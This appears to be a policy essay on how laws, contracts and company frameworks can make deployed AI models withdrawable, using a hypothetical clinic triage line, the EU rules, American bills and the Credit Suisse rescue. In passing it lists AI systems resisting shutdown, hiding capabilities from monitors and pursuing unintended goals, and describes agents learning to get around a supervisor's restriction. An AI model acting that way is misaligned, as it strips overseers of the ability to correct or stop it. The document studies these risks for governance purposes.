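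The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary way of showing compliance, goes a little further. Under Measure 4.2, companies that sign the code promise not to release a model whose systemic risks are unacceptable, and to restrict, withdraw or recall it if necessary, even when it is already in use. However, each company decides for itself whether the risks are acceptable, and the decision rule described earlier suggests that it will be reluctant to judge them unacceptable when it would lose many customers by withdrawing the model.

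### Two American bills about shutting models down

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown", which meant stopping a model's training, the model itself and every modified version under the developer's control. Developers would have had to decide in advance what conditions would trigger a shutdown.

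SB 1047 would also have required developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Perez calls it the first proposal to recognise that stopping a model can itself cause harm. But the bill did not require developers to reduce that harm. A developer could probably have complied by noting that hospitals relied on its model, without helping any of them prepare a fallback.

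Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US Congress in July. It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power. These companies would need to be able to stop the model from producing outputs, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down.

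The bill would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order any of these steps after a "covered incident". That term includes:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of damage;
- concealment by the system of its abilities or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
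- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The list reflects the sponsors' main fear, which Congressman Lieu's office describes as powerful AI systems that "go rogue" or resist human intervention. It covers other dangers less well. For example, Amazon's researchers found the Fable 5 bypass during testing, and the bill excludes structured testing, so their finding alone would probably not have justified an order.

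Under the bill, the Secretary could issue an order only after determining that an incident has occurred. The Secretary would have no emergency power while a warning about a widely used model is still uncertain.

A company that receives an order would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has carried out the order, which the department would then check. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. Perez points out that the bill does not set a time limit for an order or conditions for bringing the model back.

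The maximum fine for disobeying an order would be $20 million a day. If the model brings in more than that, or about $7.3 billion a year, the company could lose less money by paying the fine than by shutting the model down. The department could also ask the Attorney General to take the company to court, which might be a stronger threat.

Unlike SB 1047, this bill mentions fallbacks. When writing its rules, the department would have to consider requiring a way to move dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. It would also have to consider gentler measures, such as slowing a model down or disabling one capability, and the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. But it could still decide not to require fallbacks. Perez reports that the bill has been referred to a subcommittee.

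No federal law currently fills the gap. Executive Order 14,409, signed in June 2026, set up a voluntary arrangement for early government access to new models. In September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which recommends controls and audits but does not mention halting a system.

### Banks must plan to lose a supplier

DORA, the EU regulation on financial firms' technology risk, covers services that these firms buy from outside technology suppliers. Its definition of such services is broad enough to include access to an AI model. Under Article 28, a firm that relies on such a service for a critical or important function must have an exit strategy that lets it leave the supplier without disrupting its business, breaking other rules or harming the service its clients receive.

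Suppose a bank uses a model to spot fraudulent payments and to summarise meetings. The summaries are probably not critical, so the bank could do without them for a while. For fraud detection, it would have to identify an alternative, write a plan for moving its data and work there, and test the plan. It would also need contingency measures in case the supplier fails or the quality of its service falls. Article 11 separately requires financial firms to test their continuity plans at least once a year.

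Article 29 requires the bank to consider, before signing a contract, whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether the bank already relies on the same supplier or closely connected ones. Checking for such connections would be useful for AI models too. A bank that used Grok as its fallback for Claude in September 2026 might have learned beforehand that both could depend on the same computing company, if the suppliers were willing to disclose it.

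DORA works less well for an emergency withdrawal. Article 30 requires contracts for critical functions to include a transition period in which the supplier keeps providing the service while the customer moves elsewhere. A supplier can't do that if a government has ordered it to stop at once, or if the model is too dangerous to run. The customer would then have only its contingency measures to rely on.

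For important outsourcing, Britain's bank regulator expects banks to plan for both an orderly exit and a "stressed exit", such as one after a supplier's failure. The sudden loss of a model would be a stressed exit.

Under Article 42 of DORA, financial supervisors can also, as a last resort, make firms suspend their use of a service from a supplier that the EU has designated as critical, until the supplier has dealt with the risks. Unlike any of the AI laws, DORA therefore both provides for withdrawal and requires many of the affected customers to have prepared for it.

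Larkfield is not a bank, so DORA doesn't apply to it. In the United States, the HIPAA Security Rule would require a clinic chain to have an emergency plan for protecting patients' electronic records, but not one for answering their calls. Perez also looked at American continuity rules for electricity companies and banks. None of them requires an organisation to be able to provide its service without AI.

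### State laws that enforce companies' own promises

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models that mainly require disclosure. None requires a developer to withdraw a model. California's *SB 53* (2025) requires a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must include how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone. The company decides whether that response includes withdrawing the model.

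Developers in California must report such incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. They must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act defines incidents similarly but allows only 72 hours for ordinary reports. According to Perez, neither law specifies what officials should do with a report or ensures they have the power to intervene.

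Illinois governor J.B. Pritzker signed a similar law, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first in the country to require independent safety audits of frontier developers. Starting in 2028, annual audits will check whether large developers have met the law's requirements for their frameworks. Breaking its own framework can cost a developer up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

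From 1 January 2027, a large developer must have filed a disclosure statement to operate a frontier model in Illinois. This requirement is easy to meet, since the statement lists only the company's names, addresses, owners and three contacts. The contacts might help officials reach the company quickly in an emergency. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

The amount of computing power used in training determines which models these laws cover. In California and Illinois, the threshold is 10^26 operations. Ansari points out that such thresholds exclude the computing power used to run a model. They also don't reflect how many people depend on it. Withdrawing a model just below the threshold could cause very widespread disruption, but neither state's law would apply. The EU AI Act partly accounts for reach. Annex XIII lists it among the grounds for classing a model as a systemic risk,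 and presumes a high impact at 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

If a developer did promise in its framework to withdraw a dangerous model, California's law would require it to keep that promise, and Illinois's would from 2028. Both laws would still let the developer drop the promise by revising its framework, as long as it published the new version with a justification within 30 days.

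### What companies promise about models already in use

The safety policies of the three leading developers concentrate on whether to build or release a model. Perez found that none of them describes how the company would stop a model that is already running.

The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 8 July 2026 describes three scenarios that depend on what competitors do. In two of them, Anthropic commits to "delay AI development and deployment as needed". Anthropic also says it is ready to consider pausing deployment, which could cover a model already in service, but this is weaker than a commitment to pause.

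An earlier version of Anthropic's policy, from October 2024, was much clearer. In it, the company promised to withdraw a deployed model and replace it with a less capable one if the model crossed a danger threshold and Anthropic could not make it safe quickly enough.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, last updated in April 2026, requires the company to decide before each release whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company holds the model back. The assessment includes the chance that someone will bypass the safeguards, but the framework has no procedure for responding if that happens after release.

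OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework commits the company to halt further development of a model that reaches the "Critical" capability level until it has specified strong enough safeguards. Such a halt can be narrow. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached that level for cybersecurity. It moved Astra into isolated test environments and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security controls, but development continued.

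Developers do withdraw models without such a policy. OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o within days of its faulty update, though nothing in its framework required it to. But customers can't tell from these documents what would lead to a withdrawal, how quickly it would happen or what would replace the model.

Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard from 2022, an older and more general document, comes closer to answering those questions. It requires the company's developers to describe how they would roll a system back, how they would turn off individual features, and how long each step would take to reach every place where the system runs. The standard does not set a maximum time, but even an estimate would help a customer plan. If a rollback took 24 hours to reach Larkfield, its triage line would handle another 2,000 calls on the faulty version unless staff switched it off first.

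## Should the ability to withdraw a model be a condition of deploying it?

Microsoft's standard accepts any estimate of how long a rollback would take. A regulator could go further and let a company deploy a model only after showing that it can withdraw the model within a set time and with tolerable disruption. The case for requiring this demonstrated ability, or "reversibility", is strong for a triage line and weak for a tool that polishes letters, so the requirement should depend on what could go wrong.

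### A definition that an inspector could test

Han and Boyle (2026), in *From Emergence to Reversibility*, give a checkable definition of reversibility for groups of AI agents that share work and keep learning after deployment. Under their definition, a restriction is acceptable if it keeps the probability of a specified harm below a ceiling and useful service above a floor. The system is reversible as long as its supervisor has at least one acceptable restriction available. Switching everything off is never acceptable because, although it always meets the ceiling on harm, it leaves useful service below the floor.

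Suppose Larkfield's model starts to underrate half of the 100 or so calls a day that mention chest pain. Larkfield has decided to tolerate at most three dangerous misjudgements a day and to handle at least 1,900 of its 2,000 daily calls.

| Response | Calls dealt with per day | Dangerous misjudgements per day | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the faulty model | 2,000 | 50 | Too dangerous |
| Twelve nurses alone | 630 | Fewer than 1 | Too little service |
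| Questionnaire and twelve nurses | 2,000 | 2 | Acceptable |

Without the questionnaire, Larkfield would have no acceptable response, and a manager might well leave the faulty model running.

A restriction can also stop working even if nobody changes it. In Han and Boyle's example, a supervisor closes a region to deliveries by withholding new routes. The agents later learn to reuse old routes and repair broken connections, so vehicles keep entering the region even though the supervisor can still withhold new routes. A check at the point where vehicles set off would still work. Han and Boyle therefore want a written record for each restriction, listing what it blocks, the evidence that it works and the changes that call for a new test. They have not yet tried this on a real system, but the example is a good reason not to rely on a single test at launch.

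### A triage line and a writing aid

Suppose Larkfield's office staff also use the model to polish their letters. The table shows what a regulator might require for each use. The times are only examples.

| Condition | Triage line | Writing aid |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum time to withdraw | 15 minutes | One day |
| Rehearsal | Every three months, with an outside observer | Once, by the developer |
| Fallback | Questionnaire and nurses, tested on live calls | None, since staff can write their own letters |
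| Contract | Developer may withdraw at once, and Larkfield must keep a fallback | Developer may withdraw at once |
| Return to service | Independent approval after tests on recorded calls | Developer's own tests |

The time limit should reflect how quickly harm builds up. If the model misjudges 50 callers a day, a rollback that takes 24 hours leaves 50 more people with dangerous advice. If rollbacks take 15 minutes, about one more person gets dangerous advice for every two rollbacks, on average. A writing aid that spoils 50 letters a day is only annoying, so its limit could be longer. The time would be counted from the decision to withdraw the model, so the company also needs a deadline for making that decision. Otherwise it could delay the decision and still meet the limit.

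Both uses run on the same model, and the developer may not know that one of them is a triage line, so it makes sense to split the duties. The developer would have to be able to stop any customer's product quickly, and Larkfield would have to declare the critical use and maintain the fallback.

A rehearsal has to restore more than the old weights. According to *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a full recovery package may include the earlier settings, the tool and API versions, the request routing and a way to make stored memory readable again. The paper also recommends identifying irreversible actions before the new version goes live and controlling them more strictly.

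A company could easily claim to meet such a requirement without being able to withdraw its model. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that any company claiming it can stop a system should name the person who decides, give the date the arrangement took effect and publish a number that outsiders can check. They also propose that the company should have used the stop or tested it in front of an independent observer, or admit that it has done neither. Larkfield might report that its head nurse took the triage model out of service in 11 minutes on a given Monday while an inspector watched. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn against treating the number of stops as a score, because a company can also avoid harm by changing a decision after someone objects.

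### Who may bring the model back?

Stopping a model should require less evidence than restarting it. Han and Boyle propose that limited, pre-approved restrictions take effect at once and be reviewed afterwards, but that a restart require new evidence and independent approval. O'Brien and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in the Covid-19 vaccine trials. A company or its independent safety board could pause a trial when a participant fell ill, but regulators reviewed any recommendation to restart. AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one of its trials.

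Perez is more worried about restrictions that last too long, and proposes that every government stop order give reasons, state the conditions for the model's return and name who may certify that the company has met them. The order would expire after a short period unless the authority showed again that it was necessary, and affected companies could ask for a prompt review.

These proposals conflict if the evidence is still unclear when an order expires. Perez's rule would let the model return, while Han and Boyle's would keep it off. The better rule could depend on what prompted the order. An order based on an unconfirmed suspicion should expire, because otherwise an official could keep a model off the market without proving anything. Once tests have confirmed a dangerous fault, the developer should have to show that the repair works.

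A slow return to service also makes people less willing to stop a model. Fable 5 was offline for more than 18 days, and a developer that expects a similar delay will count it among the downsides of withdrawing a model. Whoever approves the return should therefore have a deadline too.

### Who carries the duties, and who pays?

Perez would require every company that can halt an agent to keep that ability and use it when ordered. The companies would agree on a plan before deployment, because an agent's model, tools and servers often belong to different firms. Voluntary cooperation may not be enough. A participant in internet companies' joint effort against the 2008 Conficker worm said the coalition "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

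Perez's second main proposal would require hospitals, banks and utilities that use AI to give the public a minimum level of service without it during an interruption. The minimum might be enough to triage patients, authorise payments or keep water running, and each sector would have its own rules. The supervising authority would also need a plan for working without AI, in case its own staff rely on the model they have to stop. For some irreversible actions, Perez suggests a compulsory delay, such as holding a payment for a time before it settles.

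O'Brien and colleagues propose that the contract that lets a developer withdraw a model would also require customers in high-stakes fields to maintain a fallback. They admit that customers may prepare a poor fallback or none. A developer could ask for the results of a recent fallback drill before it allows a critical use.

They also want developers to settle refund terms before deployment, so that the cost of refunds does not deter them from withdrawing a model. Generous refunds protect customers but make withdrawal more expensive for the developer. The mutual insurance pool could ease that conflict. In the earlier example, the developer would lose $12 million a day by withdrawing its model, so it would wait until the warning was 60% likely to be true. If the pool paid two-thirds of that loss, the developer would lose only $4 million a day and would withdraw the model once the warning was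 20% likely to be true, which is the best threshold for everyone combined. If the pool paid the whole loss, the developer could withdraw the model on the slightest rumour, at its customers' expense.

Shipowners run similar pools, but there are many shipowners, while three developers receive nearly all business spending on model APIs. One large withdrawal could exhaust a pool with so few members, and a flaw shared by several companies' models could lead them all to claim at once. The pool would need outside insurers or a cap on payments. To keep careful developers from paying for careless ones, it would also have to refuse members that skip safety tests.

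*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes enforcing such conditions by requiring a certificate for each high-risk system. The regulator could suspend the certificate after a serious incident, a false statement in the evidence or a change beyond the approved use. Insurers, regulators and operators would see the same public record. But suspending a certificate would withdraw the system, so its users would need a fallback before the regulator could safely do this.

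### Spare capacity, lax testing and false alarms

The most obvious objection is cost, since few developers could afford to keep a full second copy of every large model ready. Perez's idea of a minimum service makes the requirement much cheaper. If critical uses account for 3% of a model's traffic, the developer needs standby capacity only for that 3%, because other users can wait.

O'Brien and colleagues raise a second problem with their own proposal, which is that developers under competitive pressure may play down dangers before release and count on fixing them later. They found that some companies had delayed models for safety tests and others had rushed products out. The best reply is to require reversibility in addition to testing before release, since some harms cannot be reversed. For example, withdrawing a model does not recover the design of a dangerous virus that a user has already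 obtained and circulated. O'Brien and colleagues add that in a few areas, such as the decision to launch a nuclear weapon, even a good fallback may be riskier than limiting AI's role from the start.

Making withdrawal easier may also lead to more false alarms. O'Brien and colleagues warn that needless withdrawals harm users as well as developers, and Perez notes that even stopping an escalator without cause can injure the people on it. But if a fallback reduces the harm from each needless withdrawal by four-fifths, as in the earlier example, such withdrawals would have to become more than five times as common to do more harm in total than they would without a fallback.

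### A switch in the wrong hands

A government could use a well-designed off switch to punish a company or its customers. Anthropic raised this concern in June 2026. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Perez's rules on reasons, expiry and review address this concern directly, but they protect a company only if courts can enforce them quickly.

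Deploying a model without an off switch would not remove the danger of a government shutdown, since the government stopped Fable 5 with export controls. With a more precise switch and a clear procedure, Anthropic might have kept most users connected. But officials may issue orders more readily if each one causes less disruption.

Developers could also misuse the power to withdraw a model. Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, calls one form of this problem "authority without consequence". A developer may understand its model best, but does not know every customer's circumstances or bear all the consequences of a decision. Wang would let authorities and developers block dangerous capabilities, while the organisation that uses a model decides on particular actions. Larkfield would choose whether the model may cancel an appointment, but could not insist on access to a model that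 helps people make weapons.

Criminals might try to use the switch too. Perez wants every stop command authenticated and the sender's authority checked. Perez also discusses proposals for chips that stop working unless someone regularly renews their permission. These would make a dangerous system easier to stop, but a missed renewal could accidentally cut off a hospital.

### Small developers and published weights

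Large companies can spread the cost of drills and inspectors over more customers. A compliance cost of $2 million a year is 0.02% of revenue for a developer that earns $10 billion but 20% for one that earns $10 million. Wang argues that rules which rely on a few powerful model providers deserve especially close scrutiny because the market is already concentrated. If the duties depend on how a model is used, a small company that sells only a writing aid would have little to do, but one that sells triage software would still face high costs, which shared test facilities could reduce.

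A common rule also helps careful developers, because less cautious rivals gain less of an advantage over them if everyone must meet the same conditions.

Models with published weights are the hardest to withdraw, because nobody can recall the copies. Theft of the weights creates the same problem. O'Brien and colleagues see good reasons to give outsiders more than superficial access to models, but recommend looking for ways to do this without publishing the weights. They also suggest that policymakers examine whether the law could require developers to keep control of high-risk models.

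If every developer had to be able to withdraw its model everywhere, no one could legally publish weights. That would be too strict, because the need for withdrawal depends largely on who could be harmed. Suppose Larkfield downloads a model and runs it on its own servers. If the model gives bad medical advice, Larkfield can switch off its copy or load an older one, so its triage line can meet every condition in the table. Running its own copy also means that no foreign government could switch it off.

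Larkfield's switch cannot stop people who want to use the model for attacks, because they will keep their own copies and remove any safeguards. For published weights, the organisation that runs the model can be responsible for withdrawing it when it makes mistakes, but only testing before publication can deal with deliberate misuse. If the tests show that a model would give substantial help to someone making a biological weapon, the developer should not publish it.

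### What Credit Suisse showed about unused plans

Banks have had to prepare for their own failure since the 2008 financial crisis. A "living will", or resolution plan, describes how authorities would keep a failing bank's vital services running without a public bailout. The Financial Stability Board's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023) explains that the largest banks also need enough debt to absorb losses when authorities convert it into shares. Regulators from the countries where a bank operates meet in advance and agree who will do what. For an AI model, the equivalent would be a fallback that someone has already paid for and a plan shared by the developer, the cloud companies and the main users.

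Credit Suisse, one of Switzerland's two biggest banks, was the largest test of this system. In October 2022 customers withdrew up to 15 billion francs a day. The Swiss regulator FINMA had already begun intensive crisis planning that summer. It valued the bank twice, prepared the legal documents with foreign regulators and shortened the time needed to carry out the plan from seven to ten days to just five. The plan was ready by Sunday 19 March 2023, and FINMA could have wiped out the shareholders, turned more than 50 billion francs of debt into capital and reopened the bank on Monday.

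The Swiss authorities arranged a takeover by the rival bank UBS instead. The government promised to cover up to 9 billion francs of losses after UBS had borne the first 5 billion, and the central bank offered two credit lines of up to 100 billion francs each. An emergency decree removed the right of both banks' shareholders to vote on the deal. According to Global Relay's *How recent bank failures provide lessons for crisis management*, Agustín Carstens, then head of the Bank for International Settlements, said the original plan would have needed less public support.

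The authorities doubted that the plan would restore confidence in the bank. The Financial Stability Board lists other possible reasons for not using it, including the effect on bond markets and the risk of something going wrong in the legal process. It concludes that the plan was still useful, because FINMA would have carried it out if the merger talks had failed. The Board wrote the international standard for these plans, so it has an interest in defending them, but the evidence supports this point. Because the Swiss had a workable alternative, they could negotiate without having to accept whatever deal was offered.

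Swiss law still lacked an essential part, a public source of emergency cash for failing banks. The Parliamentary Investigation Committee's *Conduct of federal authorities in the context of the Credit Suisse crisis* (2024) criticises the government for the delay. The Financial Stability Board had recommended such a source in 2016, and FINMA and the central bank wanted it by 2018. The government settled its main features only in spring 2022 and had to create it by emergency decree in March 2023. AI customers could face a similar gap if each has a fallback contract but no provider has the capacity to serve them all at once.

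FINMA had also prepared only one kind of rescue, which did not include selling the bank, so the merger had to take place outside the formal process. A developer that has practised only a rollback could likewise have no prepared response if the older version has the same fault, so it should also rehearse removing a capability and suspending the model. The people who would make the decision should take part in these drills, because the Swiss authorities preferred another option even though their plan was technically ready.

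AI developers can rehearse a withdrawal by rolling back a model for 1% of users and restoring it an hour later, whereas regulators cannot practise wiping out a healthy bank's shareholders. Plans for withdrawing models could therefore become much more reliable than the living wills banks prepare for their own failure.

The inquiry's findings also support making the requirement enforceable. FINMA repeatedly told Credit Suisse to correct problems, in some cases for years, but very rarely issued a formal ruling. A developer would find it harder to ignore a missing fallback if it could not launch without one. However, Carstens warned that even good plans "cannot replace supervision".

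The American bank failures that spring are a warning against exempting smaller companies. Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic were not on the list of banks whose failure could threaten the world's financial system, and regulators had little planning information about them. The authorities wound up all three without rescuing their shareholders, but they had to use exceptional powers to protect depositors at two of them. A small AI company could be just as important if most hospitals in a region use its triage software.

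### Liability, market limits or duties on users alone

Lawmakers could instead make developers pay for the harm they cause by withdrawing a model too late. O'Brien and colleagues list this liability as a possible incentive, along with financial rewards for companies that prepare. If the developer in the earlier example had to pay for all $100 million of daily harm, its threshold would fall from 60% to 12%. The best threshold for everyone is 20%, but the developer would still ignore the $8 million a day that its customers lose when the model is withdrawn. Liability also comes after the harm, and a bankrupt company cannot pay. It may be enough for a writing aid, but when callers with heart attacks depend on a phone line, keeping the line working matters more than compensating them afterwards.

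Limits on market share would reduce the disruption from any single withdrawal. If the largest provider had 25% of the market instead of 40%, its rivals would need spare capacity equal to 33% of their normal load to replace it, instead of 67%. However, breaking up the market would take years and might make models more expensive. It would not help if rival models shared a fault or a data centre.

The best single alternative is to place duties only on critical users, as the EU does with banks. These users' fallbacks would help in any interruption, whether caused by a dangerous fault, a government order or a power cut. This approach would exempt writing aids and small developers. It would also encourage users to prepare for a change of supplier before they are forced into one, which the Pentagon had not done.

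But users can't inspect a closed model, restore an older version that its developer has deleted, or stop other people from using the same model for attacks. A reasonable minimum would require every developer that controls access to a widely used model to be able to stop it, and every critical user to maintain a tested fallback. Larkfield could provide its fallback with a questionnaire and twelve nurses, but only the developer could stop the model from misjudging chest pain at every other clinic that used it.
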